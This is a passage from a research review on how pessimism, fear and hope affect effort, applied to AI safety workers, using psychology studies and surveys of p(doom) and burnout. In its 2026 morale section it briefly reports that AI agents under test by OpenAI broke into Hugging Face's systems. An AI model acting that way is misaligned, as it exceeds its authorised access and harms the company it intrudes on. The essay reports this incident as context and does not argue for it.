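None of these differences was statistically significant, and fear did not clearly work better with the efficacy text. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small effect of the frightening material (d = 0.20). Republicans did not respond differently from other participants, although they made up only about 15% of the sample.

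The efficacy text did not raise efficacy in the way Witte's model requires. People who read it thought that offsetting their emissions would be easier, but not that it would do more good. They also felt more strongly that the study was trying to pressure or manipulate them. Participants overall gave the benefit of offsetting their own emissions an average rating of 0.50, and the benefit of everyone doing so only 0.77, on a scale where 0 meant no effect and 2 meant stopping climate change. So most people did not see their own contribution as hopelessly small compared with everyone's, though a strictly logical person might.

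The frightening material also raised fear only slightly, by about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 6, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations. Fear appeals raised fear by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check.

People who reported more fear donated more, with a correlation of 0.34. If fear caused all of that correlation, which is unlikely, a rise in fear of 0.13 standard deviations would add about three cents to the average donation. The group given the frightening material did give about three cents more, so the experiment can't show that fear has no effect on donations. It shows that a few pictures and a short writing task are not enough to make people who already worry about the climate much more afraid or much more generous.

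Earlier experiments don't settle the question either. Palosaari and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which adding photographs of floods and insect plagues to a text made it more frightening, but the researchers did not clearly report whether people then ordered more energy-saving light bulbs. In a 2016 dissertation, Scharks offered 1,083 people ten cents that they could keep or donate, and found no evidence that his messages raised either fear or donations. Shrum (2021) found that people gave more after writing about climate risks. Her control group didn't write about those risks, so people may have given more because they had been thinking about the climate, not because they were afraid.

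### Hope, gloom and effort

Replacing frightening messages with hopeful ones can make people complacent. In 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions with a pessimistic one. People who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distressed, and were less motivated to do something about it. The message did not make them feel more able to help.

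This resembles Vancouver's account of confidence, in which people ease off when a goal seems nearer. It also shows that an optimistic message doesn't necessarily raise efficacy. Someone who hears that emissions are falling learns that others are making progress, but learns little about what she could add. But Hornsey and Fielding measured what people said they were motivated to do, and the research on driving and vaccination suggests that such answers may not predict action.

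In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team reported a much larger experiment that measured several outcomes. They gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 climate interventions or none. The intervention designed to provoke negative emotions had the largest effect on people's willingness to share climate information, increasing it by about 12%. An exercise that made the problem feel closer to home had the largest effect on beliefs about climate change, strengthening them by 2.3%.

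People could also earn trees by working through a tedious number task. None of the interventions increased the number of trees they earned, and several reduced it. This decline doesn't prove that gloom made people lose hope, since participants who had just completed a demanding exercise may have had less patience for another. Still, a campaign that judged its success by how often people shared its message could conclude that gloom worked very well.

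Sharing bad news takes a few seconds and may help people manage fear by letting them feel that they have responded. It can also be useful if the news reaches someone who can act on it. Counting shares in an experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Warnings about AI

Research on warnings about AI has focused more on whether they worry people than on what people do next. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

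These results suggest that a warning about catastrophe can increase perceived threat. They don't show whether readers thought anything would help or took any action. No published experiment on AI extinction seems to use the design Peters and colleagues would require, which varies both the threat and the effectiveness of a remedy and then measures action.

Such an experiment would first need a remedy to recommend. Anna can respond to a leaflet about floods by buying barriers, and a smoker can respond to an anti-smoking message by quitting, but a member of the public who reads that AI may kill everyone has no such obvious next step. Researchers could ask readers to write to a legislator or donate to a safety organization, then tell half of them how earlier letters or donations had made a difference. If the frightening version increased letters only among readers who were told this, the result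 would support Witte's model. If it increased letters about equally in both groups, fear would seem to help even when people hadn't been told that letters work.

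## Do people keep working for causes they expect to lose?

Most people in the fear experiments had no special commitment to the problem they read about. AI safety researchers chose their problem, so they are more like campaigners, some of whom have spent decades opposing racism, military occupation or climate change with little success. Psychologists call such work collective action, which includes anything people do on behalf of a group to improve its situation, from signing a petition to blocking a road.

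### Does belief in success predict who takes part?

In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 sets of results on why people protest. They examined three motives: a sense of injustice, identification with the group, and group efficacy, the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. All three predicted collective action about equally well, with average correlations of 0.35 for injustice, 0.38 for identity and 0.34 for group efficacy.

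Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) enlarged the review to 403 samples and added moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of absolute right and wrong. Their online supplement separates studies of people's intentions from studies of their actions.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 |
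| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Group efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Belief in the group's power predicts behaviour much less well than it predicts intentions. Its correlation with behaviour is 0.24, which means about 42 of every 100 people in the less confident half would still be in the more active half, so many active people have relatively little faith in their group. Moral conviction was the only motive that predicted behaviour as well as it predicted intentions, but that estimate comes from just ten samples.

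Even the correlation of 0.24 may exaggerate how much the belief affects behaviour. In many of the studies, people reported what they had already done, and going on several marches may have led someone to believe in marching. Only seven of the 216 results on efficacy came from studies that allowed conclusions about causes. Those seven results had an average correlation of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.54. Selective publication is less of a worry here than in many other fields, because correlations were slightly stronger in the unpublished studies than in the published ones.

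The motives are also fairly independent of one another. In the 2008 review, group efficacy correlated at only 0.19 with identity and 0.12 with injustice. Suppose a campaigner is one standard deviation above average in identity and in her sense of injustice, but one below average in group efficacy. Using the weights van Zomeren and colleagues estimated, her predicted level of action is

0.21 (identity) + 0.28 (injustice) − 0.28 (efficacy) = 0.21 standard deviations above average.

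She has less faith in her group than most people do, but the model still expects her to be more active than they are.

To measure efficacy, researchers typically asked whether a protest would make the government more likely to change its plans, or whether people could change something together. They didn't ask for the odds of winning. A campaigner who gives her side a 10% chance could answer yes to both questions if she thinks the chance would be 5% without the protests. These studies are therefore better evidence about people who think protest is useless than about people who think they will probably lose.

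### Believing that one's own part matters

The reviews found that people with more faith in their group are more likely to take part, even though confidence could also be a reason to stay at home. A student who is sure that a march against tuition fees will succeed can skip it and still pay the lower fees, which economists call free riding.

*Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas, 2013) argued that people consider not only whether their group can succeed but also their participative efficacy, the belief that their own part will matter. In three correlational studies, among people equally confident in the group, those who believed more strongly that their own part mattered were more inclined to act.

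*Collective climate action* found something similar for local climate projects. It surveyed 652 students, 71 members of a local climate initiative and 88 visitors to a climate event. Participative efficacy consistently predicted whether people intended to join in, though identity was the most important predictor. It measured only intentions, and people who already plan to join may convince themselves that their help matters.

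Two field experiments on free riding avoid this problem because the researchers randomly chose who received new information, then measured what people did. In 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked students in Hong Kong how many of their peers they expected at a pro-democracy march, and told some of them how many planned to go. Students became less likely to march when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought. Anselm Hager and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with volunteers for a major European political party. Volunteers canvassed less when they learned that more of their colleagues planned to canvass than they had expected.

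In both experiments, people put in less effort after good news about how much others were doing for the cause, apparently because they felt less needed. This resembles Vancouver's finding that people ease off when a goal seems closer. The experiments also suggest that a campaigner might work harder after learning that few others will help, provided she still thinks her own work can make a difference. But they don't show what happens when she learns that her side will probably lose however many people turn up.

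Todd Rogers and Don Moore found that fundraising emails telling a political candidate's supporters he was narrowly behind raised more money than emails telling them he was narrowly ahead. But a candidate who is narrowly behind can still win, and donating takes only a minute, so the result may not apply to sustained work for a cause people expect to lose.

### When success is unlikely

People's belief that their group can succeed, known as group efficacy, seems to matter less where success is harder to achieve. Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguished incidental disadvantages, such as a rise in tuition fees, from structural ones, such as discrimination against an ethnic minority. Group efficacy correlated with collective action at 0.39 for incidental disadvantages and 0.25 for structural ones, while identity predicted action equally well for both. The difference for efficacy fell just short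 of significance once they controlled for the studies' methods, so it is only suggestive.

Vestergren, Sefa Uysal and colleagues (2024), in *System change, not climate change*, found that believing environmental action works was a weaker predictor of taking such action in countries with inadequate environmental policies. In authoritarian countries, where protesters have little hope that the government will give in, Arin Ayanian and colleagues found that belief in political success was unrelated to people's intention to protest. Participative efficacy, the belief that one's own participation contributes to the group's success, mattered more, as did the belief that protest would strengthen the movement. People who expect to lose the political fight may therefore be working towards a goal they expect to achieve, such as recruiting new members.

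The explanation may also be statistical. If almost everyone in a movement thinks it will lose, their beliefs vary too little to predict much about them. Experiments that change the belief avoid this problem. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes one with 103 Israelis, in a conflict where hope for peace was low. Half read that their group could bring about change by acting together, and half read that it could not. The two halves were about equally willing to act, but an experiment this small would detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about a third of the time.

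*A fight against all odds?* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) reports two larger experiments in which UK residents read invented news articles describing climate protests as successful or unsuccessful. In the first experiment (169 participants), the articles changed beliefs about protest's effectiveness by about 0.6 standard deviations. They didn't significantly change intentions to join lawful or unlawful protests, although the result for lawful protest narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance. The second experiment (267 participants) found no direct effect on intentions either.

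The optimistic article did make people in the first experiment more confident that protest could strengthen the movement, and people with that confidence intended to do more. Dono and colleagues therefore argue that belief in success affects action indirectly. However, the link between confidence and intentions is only a correlation. An exploratory analysis also suggested that good news could weaken people's sense of duty to act, though less so if they identified with the movement. Participants came from the general public, and nobody checked whether they later went to a protest.

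### Activists with little faith in success

Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025), in *A unique motivational profile for activists?*, come closest to studying people who expect to lose. They surveyed 99 Jewish Israelis who campaign against the occupation of Palestinian territory and who had been politically active for 11 years on average, with few achievements and frequent setbacks. They also surveyed two groups of racial justice activists in the United States, as well as Americans who sympathized with that cause but were mostly inactive. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

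| Group | Belief in the group's efficacy | Willingness to take future action |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli activists | 3.43 | 5.26 |
| US activists, 2015 protests | 5.26 | 4.17 |
| US activists, 2020 protests | 5.54 | 5.01 |
| US sympathizers, 2015 protests | 4.22 | 2.60 |

The Israeli activists had the least faith in their group but were the most willing to act, so low expectations and strong commitment can exist together. The averages can't show that pessimism made anyone more active, because the groups differed in many other ways and the 2020 survey listed fewer possible actions.

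Among the Israeli activists, those with more faith in the group were not significantly more willing to act. With only 99 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.26, so this faith may still have mattered. Anger predicted willingness, and so did embeddedness, which the researchers measured by asking participants how many of their friends were activists and how often those friends invited them to take part. Identification with other activists no longer significantly predicted willingness once the researchers accounted for embeddedness and a feeling of empowerment.

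An activist with many activist friends may therefore keep going because they ask her to, whatever she thinks of the odds. In the 2020 survey of 439 US activists, part of the link between being embedded in activist networks and being willing to take part seemed to come from social support, such as trusting that other activists would help if something happened at a protest. But activists also make friends by protesting, and one survey can't show which leads to which.

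Taking part can be rewarding even when a campaign is failing. Pliskin and colleagues cite interviews by John Drury and Stephen Reicher with people who protested against a new road. The protesters' feeling of power came from what they had done together and didn't depend on the protest succeeding. This feeling differs from group efficacy, the belief that the group can achieve its goal, because a person can feel strengthened by a blockade and still expect the road to open.

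All of these surveys measured willingness to act in future, and they missed anyone who had already lost faith and left.

### What people do after a campaign fails

Contacting people both before and after the result is a better way to find out who leaves. Morgana Lizzio-Wilson, Winnifred Louis and colleagues (2021) did this with 420 supporters and 419 opponents of same-sex marriage around Australia's 2017 national vote, which the supporters won. Afterwards, the supporters became more alike, while the opponents split into four groups.

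Some of the opponents, whom the researchers called resigned acceptors, gave up. Moderates became somewhat less involved but still cared about the cause. Another group stayed committed and wanted to continue with the same methods. The innovators also stayed committed but looked for new methods. They were generally the most willing to take conventional action and the most likely to justify radical action. How strongly people had identified with the cause, how much they had believed in their group and how angry they had been before the vote helped predict their responses.

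An average across the opponents would have hidden most of this. If one person quits and another doubles her efforts, the average stays the same, and a researcher might conclude that losing makes no difference. The study is also unusual in including people who lost heart, at least those who answered the second survey. But it mainly measured what people felt inclined to do. The opponents had already lost a national vote that led to a change in the law, whereas campaigners who only expect to lose can still hope to affect the result.

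Louis and her colleagues have described four responses to failure. People may identify less with the movement, try new tactics, come to see the issue in more strongly moral terms, or put in more energy, and they can do several of these at once. The title of the group's 2022 paper, *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics*, is also its main finding. Approving of a tactic is much easier than using it, so this is better evidence about attitudes than about how many people would break the law.

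Expecting failure may also change people's tactics before anything has failed. Dono and colleagues cite research by Tausch and others (2011) that found people with less faith in their group were more willing to take extreme action. Such people may feel that ordinary methods have already failed and that they have little left to lose. Someone counting only marches and petitions would see them become less active, even if they had switched to more drastic action.

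### Scientists who expect the targets to fail

Climate scientists have unusually good reasons for their pessimism, since many of them produce the forecasts. In May 2024, the Guardian published a survey of senior authors and editors who had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 2018. Of the 843 people it contacted, 380 replied. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but 77% of the scientists who replied expected at least 2.5°C this century, and almost half expected at least 3°C. Only 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5°C.

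More than half of the scientists didn't reply, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. A separate survey of 211 IPCC authors by Seth Wynes and colleagues, also published in 2024, had similar results, with 86% expecting warming to exceed 2°C.

Many of the scientists told the Guardian that they felt hopeless, angry or afraid. Others argued that the work had to continue no matter how hot the world became, because every fraction of a degree avoided would reduce suffering. The gloomy researcher in the earlier calculation could reason the same way, but climate scientists can miss the agreed target and still prevent a great deal of harm, whereas someone trying to prevent extinction gains nothing by almost succeeding.

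The Guardian asked scientists what they expected and how they felt, but didn't track their working hours. Its survey therefore can't show whether the more pessimistic scientists did more work than the others, and it largely missed people who had left climate research.

Fabian Dablander and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,220 researchers from all disciplines in 115 countries about their opinions on climate change and their actions, including advocacy, protest and changes in their own lives. Many had already taken some action and were willing to do more. Dablander's team proposed that a scientist first has to become willing to act, which is harder if she doubts that action works or doesn't identify with activists. She then needs time, skills and contact with people who are already involved. A scientist who isn't especially pessimistic may therefore still do nothing because nobody has invited her.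 The answers were self-reported, and scientists who care about climate change were probably more likely to take part.

### Hope, despair and burnout

People can be hopeful without expecting to win. Maria Ojala (2012) surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in Sweden about climate change. Those who drew hope from what they and other people could do reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, while those who were hopeful because they thought the problem was exaggerated reported less.

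Asking people only "How hopeful are you?" would group those who think their work might help with those who expect everything to be fine. A scientist who expects 2.7°C of warming can still be hopeful in the first sense, because she thinks her work might help to make it 2.6°C. Someone who is hopeful in the second sense may do nothing because she expects things to turn out well anyway.

Doubt can be divided in much the same way. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans about their reasons for hope and doubt. People who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change tended to support climate policies more and to be more politically engaged. Those who thought the matter was up to God or nature rather than humans tended to be less engaged. The first group may well have expected failure, but they thought it would result from choices people could still change. Like Ojala's,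 these surveys compared different people, so engagement may have shaped their hopes and doubts as well as being shaped by them.

Feelings about the climate also differ in how they relate to action. In a 2021 survey of 5,483 Australians by Samantha Stanley and colleagues, people who felt angrier about climate change reported more activism and better mental health, while those who felt more anxious or depressed about it reported lower wellbeing. Anger also predicted willingness to act among the Israeli activists, who had little faith in their group. People who blame someone for a bad outcome may find it easier to keep fighting than people who are only sad about it, although activism might also give people an outlet for anger that would otherwise make them miserable.

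Research on burnout includes some of the people whom surveys of current activists miss. Paul Gorski and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 animal rights activists in the United States who had burned out. The activists described the strain of constantly thinking about animal suffering, organizations that discouraged them from looking after themselves, and fights with other activists. The study had no comparison group of people who had avoided burnout, so it can't show how much each of these mattered, but several of them came from inside the movement. Although close ties to other activists may bring some people back after a defeat, conflict with fellow activists can push people out of a cause they still believe in.

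## What do AI safety workers expect, and how are they coping?

No study has tracked AI safety workers through years of good and bad news, so the evidence about them comes from a few one-off surveys and their own accounts. It suggests that most take the risk of catastrophe seriously but only a minority think it will probably happen.

### How many expect failure?

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead efforts to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. In February 2026, its organizers asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

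The typical attendee gave humanity a three-in-four chance of avoiding the bad outcome. The 75th percentile of the estimates for that outcome was 50%, so at most about a quarter of the group thought it more likely than not.

Attendees also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call humanity disempowered if its considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. People also use the term p(doom) differently. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two colleagues who say 10% and 40% may therefore disagree only about what p(doom) covers.

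A researcher might expect AI safety research to fail but humanity to survive, because governments halt development or because the danger was smaller than she thought. A 2021 survey came closer to measuring expectations for the field. In it, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. For the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30%. One respondent gave only ranges, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. The questions differ too much from the 2026 one to show whether the field has become gloomier.

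### Who was in the room?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, objected to treating the Summit's attendees as representative leaders. One thought the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and that this group accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject. He added that attendees had received memos by prominent members of the group before the poll. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The memos the critic complained about also argued for particular priorities, so they were less likely to change anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

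Another critic named groups that the Summit might have under-represented, including MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and Pause AI, which campaigns to stop companies from developing more powerful systems. An attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented. More people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the average estimate, while more academics might have lowered it, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

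The Summit's attendees were clearly more pessimistic than AI researchers in general, though. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences found a median estimate of 5% for a similar outcome. People who think the risk is tiny have little reason to enter AI safety, so this gap doesn't show that working in the field makes people gloomy.

### Doubts about the field

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It recruited most of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them post, and gave $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible response. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve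 the problem. Respondents also doubted that existing research covered the full range of plausible approaches. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

But the same researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress before human-level AI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be. Someone can believe without contradiction that the field will make significant progress but not enough. The result suggests that AI safety workers may overestimate how gloomy their colleagues are, perhaps because the gloomiest ones write the most memorable posts.

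Respondents scored higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Most were under 30 and about nine in ten were men, so some of these differences may reflect who enters technical work. A researcher who is both anxious and conscientious may worry a lot and still meet her deadlines.

Berg and colleagues also found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among those who led alignment organizations. The questions measured general optimism, such as whether respondents saw the glass as half full, not optimism about AI. Berg and colleagues suggest that good leaders believe their efforts will pay off. But only 18% of the sample, about 22 people, led an organization, and optimists may be more willing to start one.

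These answers are more than two years old. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, and some may since have changed their minds about the timing and the field's prospects.

### What do they struggle with?

In 2026, Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools, ran an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of working on very large problems. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

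The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work, which 68% reported. Impostor syndrome, the fear of secretly not being good enough, affected 60%, and 59% reported burnout. The typical respondent chose six problems from the list. Of the respondents, 52% said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet according to Greenberg, very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

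Far fewer people (29%) reported feeling hopeless or depressed. With about 80 respondents, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness and depression into one option because they often occur together. The result therefore doesn't measure how many people thought their work would fail, and some who expected failure may have felt neither hopeless nor depressed.

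Clearer Thinking also invited people who worked on climate change, animal welfare, global health, and nuclear and biological risks, but people have since quoted these figures as if they described AI safety workers. One forum writer used the survey to argue that AI safety has a serious mental health problem, and had an AI model estimate that the field loses 6% to 7% of its output as a result. The writer acknowledged that they had assumed AI safety workers resembled the rest of the sample and had only skimmed the model's reasoning.

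People who were struggling may also have been more likely to answer a survey about struggling. Clearer Thinking did invite people who had left this kind of work, whom surveys of current workers miss. But the published figures don't separate them from people still in their jobs, so it's unclear whether those who left had felt more hopeless.

Some respondents said that their anxiety eased once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had *improved* their mental health. They said that hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems before, and that the work had largely resolved it. This fits the idea that acting feels better than waiting, but people who became more hopeless because of the work may have quit.

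*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an advice essay, claims that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork. It advises people to stop if they rationally conclude that their work is too unlikely to help. The survey gives some reason to doubt the claim about burnout. If 59% of people reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression, at least half of those with burnout reported neither hopelessness nor depression. The essay could still be right about AI safety workers in particular, since nobody has published their answers separately.

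### Insecure jobs or a frightening subject?

The survey started a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the strain has much to do with fear of the end of the world. One commenter used an AI model to find similar figures for early-career academics, most of whom don't study threats of that kind.

| Problem | Clearer Thinking's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
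| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a depressive disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over their mental health at work |

The academic figures come from several surveys that used different questions, and the loneliness survey took place during the pandemic. Worrying about work is also much milder than symptoms of a disorder. The table shows only that the respondents' complaints are not unusual among ambitious young people in demanding jobs. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety might prefer to blame the importance of their work because that is more flattering than blaming long hours and competition for status.

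Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. The commenter argued that if AI safety workers are just as distressed without those pressures, the subject itself must be adding to their distress.

A commenter named Bene replied that jobs in AI safety are not secure either, comparing them to postdocs, the temporary research posts that many academics hold after a doctorate. One estimate put full-time staff at AI safety organizations at about 1,100 in 2025, and another projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places for 2026. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, and then people have to apply for something else. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another.

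MATS, one of the largest training programmes for AI safety researchers, followed up with 18 people five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, which often depends on grants, and three were unemployed. The sample is small, but insecure work helps explain why someone might feel anxious without thinking about extinction. However, AI safety fellowships often pay better than academic posts.

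Insecure work probably contributes to the strain, but a comparison between two fields can't show how much. A better test would compare permanent and temporary staff within AI safety. Permanent staff should be much better off if insecurity explains most of the distress, but not if the subject of the work does. It would also help to ask each person to estimate the odds, because Clearer Thinking's published results don't include those estimates. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group therapy programmes for effective altruists, has promised to publish a survey of their mental health and productivity, but its respondents will also work on many different causes.

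Therapists and programme staff report problems that neither defensive pessimism nor learned helplessness fully covers. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes patterns that go well beyond fear of doom. A participant in a summer residency for AI safety workers in California noticed that people shared offices, homes and parties with colleagues, so they were still surrounded by the subject after they stopped working. One resident had planned a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. However, therapists mostly meet people who are struggling, and a residency is an unusually intense place to work.

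### What pessimists say keeps them going

Yudkowsky published his "Death with Dignity" post on April Fools' Day in 2022 and left some doubt about how much he was joking. In it, he measured dignity by the log odds of survival and rejected giving up because that would not improve those odds. Some readers still took the slogan as advice to give up.

Under this scoring, doubling the odds of survival always earns the same amount of dignity, so raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 10% to about 18%. This lets someone with a very low estimate see her work as a real achievement. But the second improvement saves about 80 times as many lives in expectation, so the score is better for motivation than for comparing projects that start from different odds.

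Ladish's alternative was to focus on the few remaining ways to succeed. Rodriguez describes doing something similar. She reasons that humanity may be doomed whatever she does, or may never have faced a serious problem. She lets herself feel sad about the first possibility and works for the cases in which her effort could make a difference. Greenberg told her that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that people don't need high odds to have something worth doing.

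This approach can go wrong if people become too specific about the worlds they are working for. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against planning around one convenient assumption after another. Suppose a researcher assumes that progress will slow down, that governments will cooperate and that her favourite method will work, and gives each an independent 20% chance. Her plan then has less than a 1% chance of applying. Rodriguez's version is safer because it assumes only that effort can matter, without specifying how.

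Another essay on LessWrong separates three things that people often treat as one: believing that a plan will work, feeling good about it, and working on it. It describes three imaginary people who work equally hard. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to succeed and feels good about it. Bob gives his plan less than a 10% chance but is proud of his colleagues for attempting something so difficult. Carol gives hers the same low chance and feels frustrated and hopeless. She might keep working out of habit, to impress her friends, because she has something to protect, or because she has nothing better to do.

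The essay suggests this confusion is why people thought MIRI had given up. MIRI's leaders said sadly that survival was very unlikely, so readers assumed they had stopped working. The characters show that a person could have any combination of the three, but Carol is invented, so the essay can't show how many people like her exist or how long they stay that way.

Readers described their own ways of coping. One compared AI safety workers to soldiers, who mostly fight for the people beside them rather than for ideals. Another ranks the options, picks the best, and then doesn't think about the odds again unless something important changes. A third said that anarchists have had no hope since 1936 and have never stopped fighting. Someone less settled repeats that there is still hope, and tries not to question it for fear of becoming miserable.

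One reader also argued that people make *more* of a difference when the odds of survival are low, since moving from 5% to 5.0001% is a larger proportional improvement than moving from 51% to 51.0001%. But both changes add the same 0.0001 percentage points to the chance of survival, just as the gain was the same for the hopeful and gloomy researchers.

These accounts all come from people who were still engaged enough to write them. Someone who tried the same methods and quit would be less likely to post about them. People may also be wrong about what keeps them going. Rodriguez admitted to Greenberg that she had long believed she worked hard purely to do good, but realized on reflection that she also wanted others to admire her for it.

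### Morale and departures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A LessWrong writer reported afterwards that some people in AI safety had begun to say "we are in the endgame". The writer thought this was still rare but expected it to spread. Some colleagues were under severe stress, some had become defeatist, and others carried on as if nothing unusual were happening.

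The writer worried mainly that desperate people might do something harmful enough to cancel out everyone else's efforts, rather than that people would stop working. The post gives no figures, and the writer had only anecdotes to support the claim that colleagues became more productive after getting psychological help.

Other people disagreed about what that help should look like. One reader said the right attitude depends on how much time is left. If a catastrophe is a year away, it might make sense to put off a holiday, but someone who does that for 20 years will probably burn out. Another warned against getting emotional support, career advice and research ideas from the same small group, because such a group can turn into a cult. But people who do confidential work may have few alternatives, because they can't describe it to an outside therapist. A third shared a passage by C. S. Lewis,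 who told readers frightened of the atomic bomb to go on working, teaching, bathing their children and playing darts.

Some AI safety workers leave their jobs. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026), an unsigned blog post, Mrinank Sharma resigned in February from the AI company Anthropic, where he had led research on safeguards. His public letter said, "The world is in peril." The post describes his resignation as part of an exodus from AI companies, but showing an exodus would require comparing the number of departures with the number of people who stayed, and with turnover in other technology jobs. Staff who resign with a public warning also attract far more attention than those who leave for ordinary reasons such as better pay.

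People who leave an AI company may stay in the field. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue his work on alignment. A list of resignations from OpenAI would include him, although he had lost confidence in his employer and not in the work.

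## What does the research predict about AI safety researchers who expect failure?

Ruth, Samuel, Ines and Viktor all work on AI safety, and each gives the field a 10% chance of success. If failure means catastrophe, all four have a p(doom) of 90%. But they view their own work differently. Ruth gives her project a 40% chance of working and thinks a working project would add 0.1 percentage points to the field's chance. Samuel is as confident in his ability as Ruth is in hers, but thinks AI companies will ignore whatever he produces. Ines agrees with Ruth that such a project would help, but gives herself only a 5% chance of making it work. Viktor doubts both his ability and that AI companies would use what he produces.

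By the same multiplication as before, Ruth's work adds 0.04 points on average, Ines's adds 0.005, and Samuel's and Viktor's add nothing. Ruth therefore has eight times as much reason to work as Ines, and Samuel and Viktor have none, although all four would report the same p(doom) in a survey.

The table applies the main theories to these researchers, assuming they care equally about the outcome. It includes distress only where a theory makes a prediction about it.

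| Theory | Ruth: able, and her work matters | Samuel: able, but his work changes nothing | Ines: doubts her ability, but the work matters | Viktor: doubts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × value | Weak effort, leaves if something better comes up | Same as Ruth | Same as Ruth | Same as Ruth |
| Atkinson, for an ambitious person's own project | Strong effort, since her odds are near even | Strong effort, from pride in the project | Weak effort | Weak effort |
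| Brehm | Works as hard as the task demands | No effort | Works harder than Ruth, or stops | No effort |
| Bandura | Works hard and persists | Gives up without doubting himself | Tries less, gives up early, dwells on her failings | Gives up, dwells on his failings |
| Vancouver | Works, but relaxes if she feels nearly finished | Stops | Prepares harder while she thinks she can catch up | Stops |
| Revised helplessness theory | Persists, with the least distress | Passive and distressed, but keeps his self-esteem | Passive and distressed, and thinks less of herself | Passive and distressed |
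| Witte | Frightened, and acts | Avoids the subject and may look calm | Avoids the subject and may look calm | Avoids the subject and may look calm |
| Research on collective action | Takes part | Takes part if conviction or friends move him | Less likely to take part | Takes part if conviction or friends move him |
| Goal disengagement | Has no reason to let go | Leaves and feels some relief | Moves to a task she can do | Leaves and feels some relief |
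| **Main disagreement** | Whether confidence makes her relax | Whether pride or friends keep him working | Whether doubt raises or lowers her effort | Whether friends keep him in the field |

Most of the theories predict that Ruth will work hard and Viktor will stop. Their predictions differ most for Ines. Bandura would expect her doubts to make her avoid the project, and Vancouver, to make her prepare for it. Who is right may depend on whether she thinks she can still learn what she lacks.

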